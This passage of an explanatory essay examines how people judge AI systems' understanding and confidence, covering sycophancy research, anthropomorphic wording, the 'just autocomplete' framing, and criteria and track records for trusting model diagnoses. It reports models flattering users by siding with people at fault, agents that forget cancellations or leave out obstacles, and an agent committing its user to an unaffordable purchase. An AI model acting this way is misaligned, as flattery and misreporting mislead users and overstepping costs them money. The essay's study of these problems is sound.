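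Readers who don't know a subject have little protection against wrong answers. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers 80% of the time and with its right answers 71% of the time. The difference may be due to mistaken beliefs they already held, since the questions were about things few people know. Participants could notice when a paragraph contradicted itself, but they couldn't tell from a consistent paragraph whether it was true.

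Experts in a hurry can make the same mistake, like the reviewers on Kretschmer's committee who gave good marks to a paper with empty proofs.

People also tend to see more confidence in a machine than in a person who behaves the same way. In Colombatto and Fleming (2026), *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants watched another agent decide which of two fuzzy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. They rated the robot 54 on average and the person 46, although the researchers had given both the same accuracy and response times.

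The gap also appeared when the researchers described the machine as a "computer algorithm", so it did not depend on the word "robot". It appeared in a general-knowledge quiz too, but not clearly in a task that involved recognising emotions. In another version, participants could take the agent's advice, and they took more from the algorithm than from the person.

A final experiment tested where the impression of confidence comes from. Participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. Even after the two became equally accurate, participants saw more confidence in the one that had started well. A reputation for accuracy can therefore affect how people read each new answer, even when the answer does not deserve that reputation. In the first experiment, the gap between robot and person was largest at the start and shrank as participants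 watched more decisions, so people adjusted to what they saw.

These agents only pointed at images or chose answers, so the experiments are not direct evidence about written explanations. But people used speed as one cue, judging an agent more confident the faster it answered. Speed is a reasonable cue to a person's confidence, whereas a language model's speed may depend on the length of the text, the settings and how busy the company's servers are.

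### What people expect of a partner

A good partner will disagree when the other person is making a mistake, so someone who thinks of a model as a partner may take its agreement as a second opinion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all the posters to be at fault, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

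In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

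The experiment compared a flattering model with one instructed to find fault, so the gap between a flattering model and a fair one might be smaller. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree less readily. Still, participants had trouble recognising flattery. They called the agreeable model "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants used such words for the critical one.

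The other experiment, in which 804 people read replies to invented disputes, also varied the model's tone. A chatty style with phrases like "I'm here for you" made no difference to who participants thought was in the right. The model's agreement misled them just as much in a machine-like style, so removing the human-like tone from an assistant would not solve this problem.

People also expect a partner to remember what they agreed and to say when something has gone wrong. Models sometimes fail at both, as the forgotten cancellations and unmentioned obstacles showed. The experiments on videos, design and wording did not measure whether the word "partner" makes users less alert to such failures. That seems likely at least for users who have never worked with an agent before, because they have little to go on except what "partner" normally means.

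### More results, less insight

Scientists can make a similar mistake about their own understanding. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI tools could lead researchers to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. Researchers may think they understand something more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those they can test with the tool. And they may treat the tool as objective, although its training data and design reflect particular points of view.

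The networks that learned the paths of planets illustrate the first illusion. An astronomer could use one to predict where a planet will be next week and feel that she understood planetary motion well, without having learned anything about gravity. A psychologist who replaced volunteers with a language model might fall for the second. The model can answer a questionnaire about pain any number of times, so questionnaire studies become cheap, and studies of people in actual pain look slow and expensive by comparison.

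Messeri and Crockett made an argument about risks but did not measure how often scientists are deceived. Buzzard and Tao both made clear that people did not yet understand the Riemann proof well, so they were not deceived about it.

Mathematicians had an advantage, however, because 17 million lines of uncommented code cannot give anyone the illusion of understanding. That illusion is more likely when a model supplies a short, well-written explanation with its result. People in Rozenblit and Keil's study discovered gaps in their own knowledge when they had to explain a mechanism themselves, and a researcher who lets the model write the explanation loses that chance.

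### The doctor and the case

Suppose someone at the hospital tells the doctor with the perplexing case that the new system "understands the case". She has uploaded the patient's notes, a letter from another hospital and a scan, and the system suggests a rare disease and explains it very well. If a trusted colleague had done this, she could reasonably take several things for granted. With a model, each of them needs checking:

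| What she would assume about the colleague | What may have happened with the model | The check she might skip |
|---|---|---|
| They have read the whole file | The letter failed to upload | Look at the list of files the system received |
| Someone who explains the disease so well can also read the scan | It misjudged the position of a shadow | Compare its description with the radiologist's report |
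| They would say the same tomorrow | Its answer depended on the order of the symptoms | Ask again in a new conversation, with the facts in a different order |
| They have heard that the laboratory corrected a blood result | It is still using the old result | Send the correction and ask what changes |
| They would mention anything that had stopped them | It could not open a database of drug interactions and left this out | Check which searches succeeded |

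The statement that misled her might be partly true. The model could represent the disease accurately, use that representation to reach its answer, and still fail in all five ways. "The case" includes the disease, the contents of a particular file, a particular image and what has happened since Monday. A system can understand the disease without having any information about those recent events. This gap rarely matters with a human colleague, because someone who knows the disease and has agreed to help will normally find out the rest.

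Her training gives her some protection. In the study by Reani and colleagues, people who knew less about finance found a human-like adviser's recommendations less risky, but people who knew more did not. But she is consulting the system because this case is outside her experience, so she may be closer to a beginner on the question that matters most. She can still compare a list of files and read a radiologist's report without knowing anything about the rare disease.

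The word "understands" is not solely to blame. Wording changed people's opinions so little in the experiments that one remark from someone at the hospital may not affect what a clinician does. If the system has been right about her last thirty patients, she may skip checks even when no one has described the system to her.

### "Just autocomplete"

People who worry about these mistakes often prefer to call a language model "just autocomplete". The phrase reminds users that a fluent answer may be false, but it also invites some wrong inferences. A phone's autocomplete cannot do research or make purchases, so someone who takes the comparison seriously will not expect a language model to do these things either.

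Such reasoning can lead people to underestimate a system, as Bender and Koller did when they used the octopus to predict that it would fail at anything new. A doctor who made the same assumption might dismiss a correct diagnosis because no textbook describes that combination of symptoms, leaving her patient no better off than if she had accepted a wrong one. People judging hotel reviews made a similar mistake when they overruled an AI system that was usually right, though nobody knows how many did so because they thought of it as a mere program.

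Calling a system "autocomplete" can also make people underestimate the harm it can do. A phone's autocomplete normally does nothing worse than put an embarrassing word into a message, but the agent in Yao's Davos example committed its user to a sponsorship he could not afford. He faced the same bill whether the network inside the agent wanted anything or merely predicted text. Someone who thinks of an agent as autocomplete has little reason to limit its access to a bank account or to read its messages before they go out.

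Mechanical language can even make people trust a system too much. Many people expect a machine to be neutral and precise, and participants in Colombatto and Fleming's experiments attributed extra confidence to something described only as a "computer algorithm". A user who would distrust a friend's flattery may accept the same flattery from a program, assuming that a program has no reason to flatter anyone.

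The machine video comes closest to testing deflationary wording, and its results were mostly encouraging. Viewers did not attribute fewer mental capacities to models than people who saw no video did. But they felt more positive about models (4.98 against 4.48 on the seven-point scale), were more confident that they could get models to do what they wanted, and were better at resisting Theta's contradictory answers. However, the video spent several minutes explaining how a model produces text, so these results may not apply to a phrase like "just autocomplete", which explains almost nothing. Participants also answered only factual questions, so the experiment could not test whether viewers would have given an agent too much freedom.

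## Whether more exact descriptions are possible

"It understands your case" and "it's just autocomplete" can both mislead a doctor, so several writers have looked for better wording. Some would stop describing AI in mental terms, others would keep the terms but state their limits, and Queloz and Beckmann would change what "understand" means when applied to a model.

### Dropping mental terms

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs flattering names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Someone who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what they ought to prove. McDermott suggested naming the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implemented part of understanding.

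*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) applies this complaint to most of the current vocabulary. Bender and Inie object to "think" and "understand", but also to saying that someone "asked" a chatbot a question or that it "told" them something, because these words imply that it can take part in communication. They also reject words like "co-write", which present a model as a collaborator rather than a tool. They propose saying who uses a system and what for. For example, they would say what a model is "good for" instead of calling it "good at" translation, which suggests a skill.

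Much of their argument is about responsibility. A sentence like "ChatGPT helps the students" leaves out the people who build and use the system. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly argues that it is less clear who is responsible when a system is said to have "decided" than when a company is said to have "configured, tested, and deployed a model with known limitations".

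In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) bases his case for caution on what gives words like "know" their normal meaning. He imagines that Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a chatbot. Both answer "Burundi". Bob realises that Alice wants to know, and he could check a map, argue about it or change his mind. The network inside the chatbot only computes which words are likely to come next. It may *contain* knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but people don't mean it literally when they say that Wikipedia knows something. Saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed is harmless for the same reason. Language models are so much more impressive that people are tempted to take such phrases literally.

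Queloz and Beckmann count Shanahan among the deflationists, but he rejects the view that a model is "just" a predictor. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that words like "believe" apply most naturally to creatures that find things out and then act differently. A person asked whether a pot is full can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. The need for caution in using these words gradually lessens as developers add images, tools and robot bodies. By this standard, "believe" is a better fit for an agent that reads an error message and corrects its code than it was for the chatbots of 2022.

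Keller and Eisenmann cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* that recommended editing publications to avoid anthropomorphism. The Associated Press, whose style guide many journalists follow, also advises against language that attributes human characteristics to AI, as Meir reports in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The guide's 2026 edition adds an entry on "AI agent". *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the entry describes systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and tells writers to explain the specific use. Despite the AP's advice on wording, this definition still describes a system as acting for someone.

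Journals' rules on AI, like those for mathematics papers, often concern disclosure and responsibility rather than wording. One example is *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*, the policy of the Canadian medical journal BCMJ. Authors following the AMA manual, a style guide for medical writing, should use a neutral descriptive term and then give the product's name, version, maker and dates of use, according to a library guide from Quinnipiac University. They can do this without deciding whether the product understands anything.

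Most writers in the field still describe AI in human terms. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, by Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, found some human-like description of AI in 74% of one year's abstracts from a leading language-technology conference and in 88% of news articles from the same period. But such counts depend on what the researchers include. In a study described by News From The States, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune expected to find a great deal of humanising language but did not. Even "learns", read in context, did not always imply that the technology was like a person.

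The main objection to dropping mental terms is that their replacements often leave out something true. The Raspberry Pi Foundation (2025) suggests that teachers replace "understands" with "processes". But a model processes every question, even those it gets completely wrong, and LOOK-UP processes 2.5 seconds before returning nothing.

Making a person the subject of the sentence can also mislead. "Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis" is true, but it suggests that all the main ideas were his, though he credits Claude with the suggestion about √X. "A man used an agent to buy a sponsorship at Davos" suggests that he meant to buy one, which he didn't. It is more accurate to write that the agent agreed to the sponsorship and the man had to pay for it. The writer can add a second sentence about what the company that made the agent had tested.

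The experiments on wording also weaken the argument that human terms create misplaced trust, since changing the terms made little difference. The arguments about accuracy and responsibility do not depend on whether wording affects trust.

### Keeping the terms and stating their limits

Lin (2026) thinks in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that people who call these systems "just autocomplete" and people who call them a "protomind" make the same kind of mistake, which is to treat one real feature of the systems as the whole. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, which is reliable competence at a task, from human-like understanding, and warns against treating fluent text as evidence of beliefs or desires. Anyone making a claim about a system should say which tasks it can reliably perform, and with which tools and settings.

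In April 2026, the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science were telling authors in their policies that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creative and critical thinking as all or nothing. A better question is which creative or critical tasks are at issue, and how reliably the particular system performs them.

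Chen and colleagues offer a five-step procedure for checking claims of the form "S understands T". Applied to "GPT-6 Astra understands mathematics", it might go like this:

1. Specify the system. It is GPT-6 Astra with the ability to run Python code, not the network alone.
2. Specify the target. "Mathematics" is too broad, so try research-level problems with checkable answers.
3. Choose a sense of "understand". Here it is ability, with no requirement about history or experience.
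4. Compare the evidence with the claim, and narrow the claim if necessary. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but solved only two of 68 open Erdős conjectures, so the target has to exclude most open problems.
5. State the result: with Python, GPT-6 Astra can solve nearly all research-level problems of the Tier 4 kind, but rarely solves an open conjecture on a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

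The final claim no longer contains the word "understands." Putting it back would add a prediction that the model will do about as well on new problems of the same kind. Chen and colleagues note that researchers usually mean something like this, since they rarely care only about the test questions.

A serious weakness of this approach is that people repeat claims without their limits, as happened with two of Lin's own examples. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of large models, including where their data came from and the harm that human-like text can do. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with data compression. Both became general theories of AI when people repeated them outside their original context, and people could easily shorten "functional understanding" to "understanding" in the same way.

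Some people may also benefit from the ambiguity. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni describe "strategic polysemy" in an abstract quoted in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). Terms such as "hallucination" and "agent" have a narrow technical definition and much broader human associations. A company could use the associations to advertise a product, then fall back on the definition if challenged. Limits are harder to lose when the main claim includes them. For example, someone would have to rewrite "solves research problems with known answers" to turn it into a claim about all of mathematics.

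### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann think that people who rely on AI cannot give up the concept of understanding even if they give up the word. Their "reintroduction argument" returns to the doctor with the perplexing case:

1. The doctor has to decide how far to trust the model's diagnosis.
2. A mathematical description of the model applies equally well whether the diagnosis is accurate or absurd, so it does not help her decide.
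3. "Pattern-matching" does not help either, unless she separates sound pattern-matching, which tracks the causes and effects of the disease, from shallow pattern-matching, which tracks the wording of medical texts.
4. If she trusts a diagnosis because the pattern-matching behind it is sound, she is drawing the conclusions that people normally draw from understanding.
5. She has therefore brought the concept of understanding back under another name.

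They support the fourth step with questions she might ask. Would the diagnosis change if the relevant facts were different? Would the model still succeed on an unfamiliar case? Does the diagnosis fit the model's output about the disease's course and treatment? Has the model reduced many cases to an underlying rule? Philosophers have based accounts of understanding on each of these criteria.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "it's all statistics" settles whether to trust a model. But it may also imply that some weather programs understand the weather, which few people would say. A forecaster also has to distinguish a program that calculates how air moves from one that extends last week's trend, and has good reason to trust the first more in unusual weather.

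Queloz and Beckmann could answer that the forecaster is using a simpler version of the same concept, since they claim only that the doctor will bring back understanding or "a recognisable descendent of it". Bender and Inie could accept that and still avoid the word "understanding", because they object to what it implies beyond sound pattern-matching, such as an intention to communicate. The argument gives the doctor a strong reason to draw the distinction but a much weaker reason to use the word "understanding" for it.

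### A revised criterion

Having defended the concept, Queloz and Beckmann revise it to fit networks in which many mechanisms work in parallel. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when its output comes from "sound circuitry". Circuitry is sound if it mirrors the parts of the subject that matter for the task, does so by more than accident, and would reliably give correct results if the model used it properly. It must meet four conditions:

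- It is present in the model.
- The case activates it.
- The model applies it correctly to the case.
- It controls the output, without less reliable mechanisms overriding it.

The circuitry may consist of several mechanisms that suffice only together, and different circuitry may suffice in different cases. Soundness requires both the right structure and reliable results, so the criterion combines the model account with the ability account, but it does not require conscious experience.

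The criterion also separates the *depth* of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably the model uses that circuitry. The taxi network had a good map of Manhattan but often lost track of the taxi, so its understanding was fairly deep but had a weak hold. A network that always followed a crude rule would have the opposite problem. The two might score similarly on tests but would need different repairs. Queloz and Beckmann suggest more pretraining where sound circuitry is missing, and posttraining where the model has it but does not use it reliably. If the model only lacks room to work through a problem, letting it reason for longer may be enough.

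### Whether anyone can check it

Nobody can apply this criterion in full to a frontier model today. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the largest models are too complex to reverse-engineer completely, and propose studying one type of task at a time. They note that companies' reports on new models increasingly include evidence from inside the network. But the doctor cannot produce a trace like the one for preeclampsia herself, and she would need one for a disease she has not yet identified.

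Researchers may not know what to look for inside a model that does advanced mathematics. They could recognise the circles Llama uses for addition because they already knew how addition works. Number theorists are still working out why the Riemann proof succeeds, so it is hard to say what a sound internal representation of it would look like.

Shanahan had reached a similar conclusion in 2022. He wrote that the only way to fully trust the arguments of a language model working alone would be to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism that follows logic faithfully. He disagrees with Queloz and Beckmann about vocabulary, but all three would look for much the same evidence.

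When researchers cannot look inside a model, Queloz and Beckmann recommend tests of behaviour, which the doctor can use. Besides reordering the symptoms, she can change a detail that should affect the diagnosis. The patient in the preeclampsia example had a blood pressure of 162/98. If the model were just as confident of preeclampsia when told her pressure was normal, the doctor would have good reason to distrust it. These tests give only indirect evidence about the model's circuitry, and someone who holds the ability account could recommend the same ones.

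### Whether track records could do the job instead

The doctor may not be able to judge the model's answer about her patient from how often it has been right. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model could score 95% on a medical test by using shortcuts that fail on her patient. A record from real patients is better evidence, but she needs to know which of them were relevantly similar to hers. That depends on the cause of the illness, which she is trying to find out.

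This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single benchmark score, but the doctor can avoid the circularity by choosing comparison cases based on what she knew *before* the diagnosis, such as the patient's age and symptoms and the fact that the case had puzzled her colleagues. Suppose the hospital has 100 such cases in which the model gave a confidence of 80%, and the diagnosis later proved right in 79. The model is then well calibrated for these cases, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The doctor can treat a new answer of "80%" as roughly that without taking a view on what happens inside the network, just as doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

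She cannot tell from such a record whether her patient is among the 21 for whom the model would be wrong, and the record may not hold if the company replaces the model with a new version. The record is also less precise for rare cases. If the model had been right in eight of only ten comparable cases, the 95% interval for its long-run accuracy would run from about 44% to 97%. Evidence about internal mechanisms would help most here, since a sound mechanism gives some reason to expect success beyond the recorded cases. But someone would have to show that diagnoses that seem to come from sound mechanisms are right more often than others.

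Where there are many comparable cases with known outcomes, practitioners can decide how far to trust a model largely from a calibrated record. Queloz and Beckmann therefore overstate their case when they write that practitioners cannot decide this without a view of what the model has understood.

### Two claims rewritten

The sentence "The model is a collaborator that understands number theory" does not identify the system or say in what sense it understands. It also omits the evidence, the known failures and who answers for mistakes. A fuller version, based on the Riemann proof, might read:

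In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the result. Alpöge reports that he chose the setting and that Claude proposed a crucial step. An attempt in August without expert guidance had failed. Claude therefore understands some number theory in the sense that it can help an expert extend it. Nobody has published evidence about its internal model of the proof, and neither Alpöge nor Claude had produced a readable explanation when the proof appeared. Alpöge is responsible for the proof and for explaining it.

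This description is about ten times as long as the original, and under the AMA rule it would also need to state the model's version. It describes what each party did, so readers can decide for themselves whether to call Claude a collaborator.

The rewrite is longer than the original sentence and loses its prediction, which was vague but would interest a number theorist with a different problem. It describes one success and one failure, so that reader has to guess what would happen with their own problem. A shorter version would be "Claude can extend number theory with an expert and a proof checker, but has struggled to explain the result." This is easy to remember and roughly right, but it omits the evidence and who is responsible.

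For products, Hosea and Haned take the claim "The AI understands customer sentiment" and suggest describing a model that analyses opinions on social media and determines whether they are positive or negative. This is a clear improvement because it names the task. ("Analyses" and "determines" are arguably still human terms.) It does not say how well the model works or who checks it. With an invented product and invented figures, a company could write:

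> OpinionSort 2.1 labels English social media posts about our products as favourable or unfavourable. In a test on 2,000 posts, its labels matched our staff's on 91% of all posts but only 64% of sarcastic ones. Replacing one product's name with another's changed 3% of its labels. We have not tested it in other languages. Our research team checks 100 labels a week and is responsible for any report based on them.

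"Understands" here means only that the labels usually match the staff's. Swapping the names tests for the kind of shortcut GPT-2 used when it classified film reviews partly by the actors' names.

This version loses a phrase that people with different training can share. Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems* gives the example of the word "red". A buyer can ask for a system that detects red without knowing that an engineer might define it as a pixel value of (232, 3, 3), though someone eventually has to settle on a definition. A sales manager and a programmer can likewise discuss "customer sentiment" before anyone decides how to count a sarcastic post.

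An advertisement could fit the description "Labels English posts as favourable or unfavourable, matching our staff 91% of the time." But this description omits the result for sarcastic posts, which a company with sarcastic customers would most need to know.
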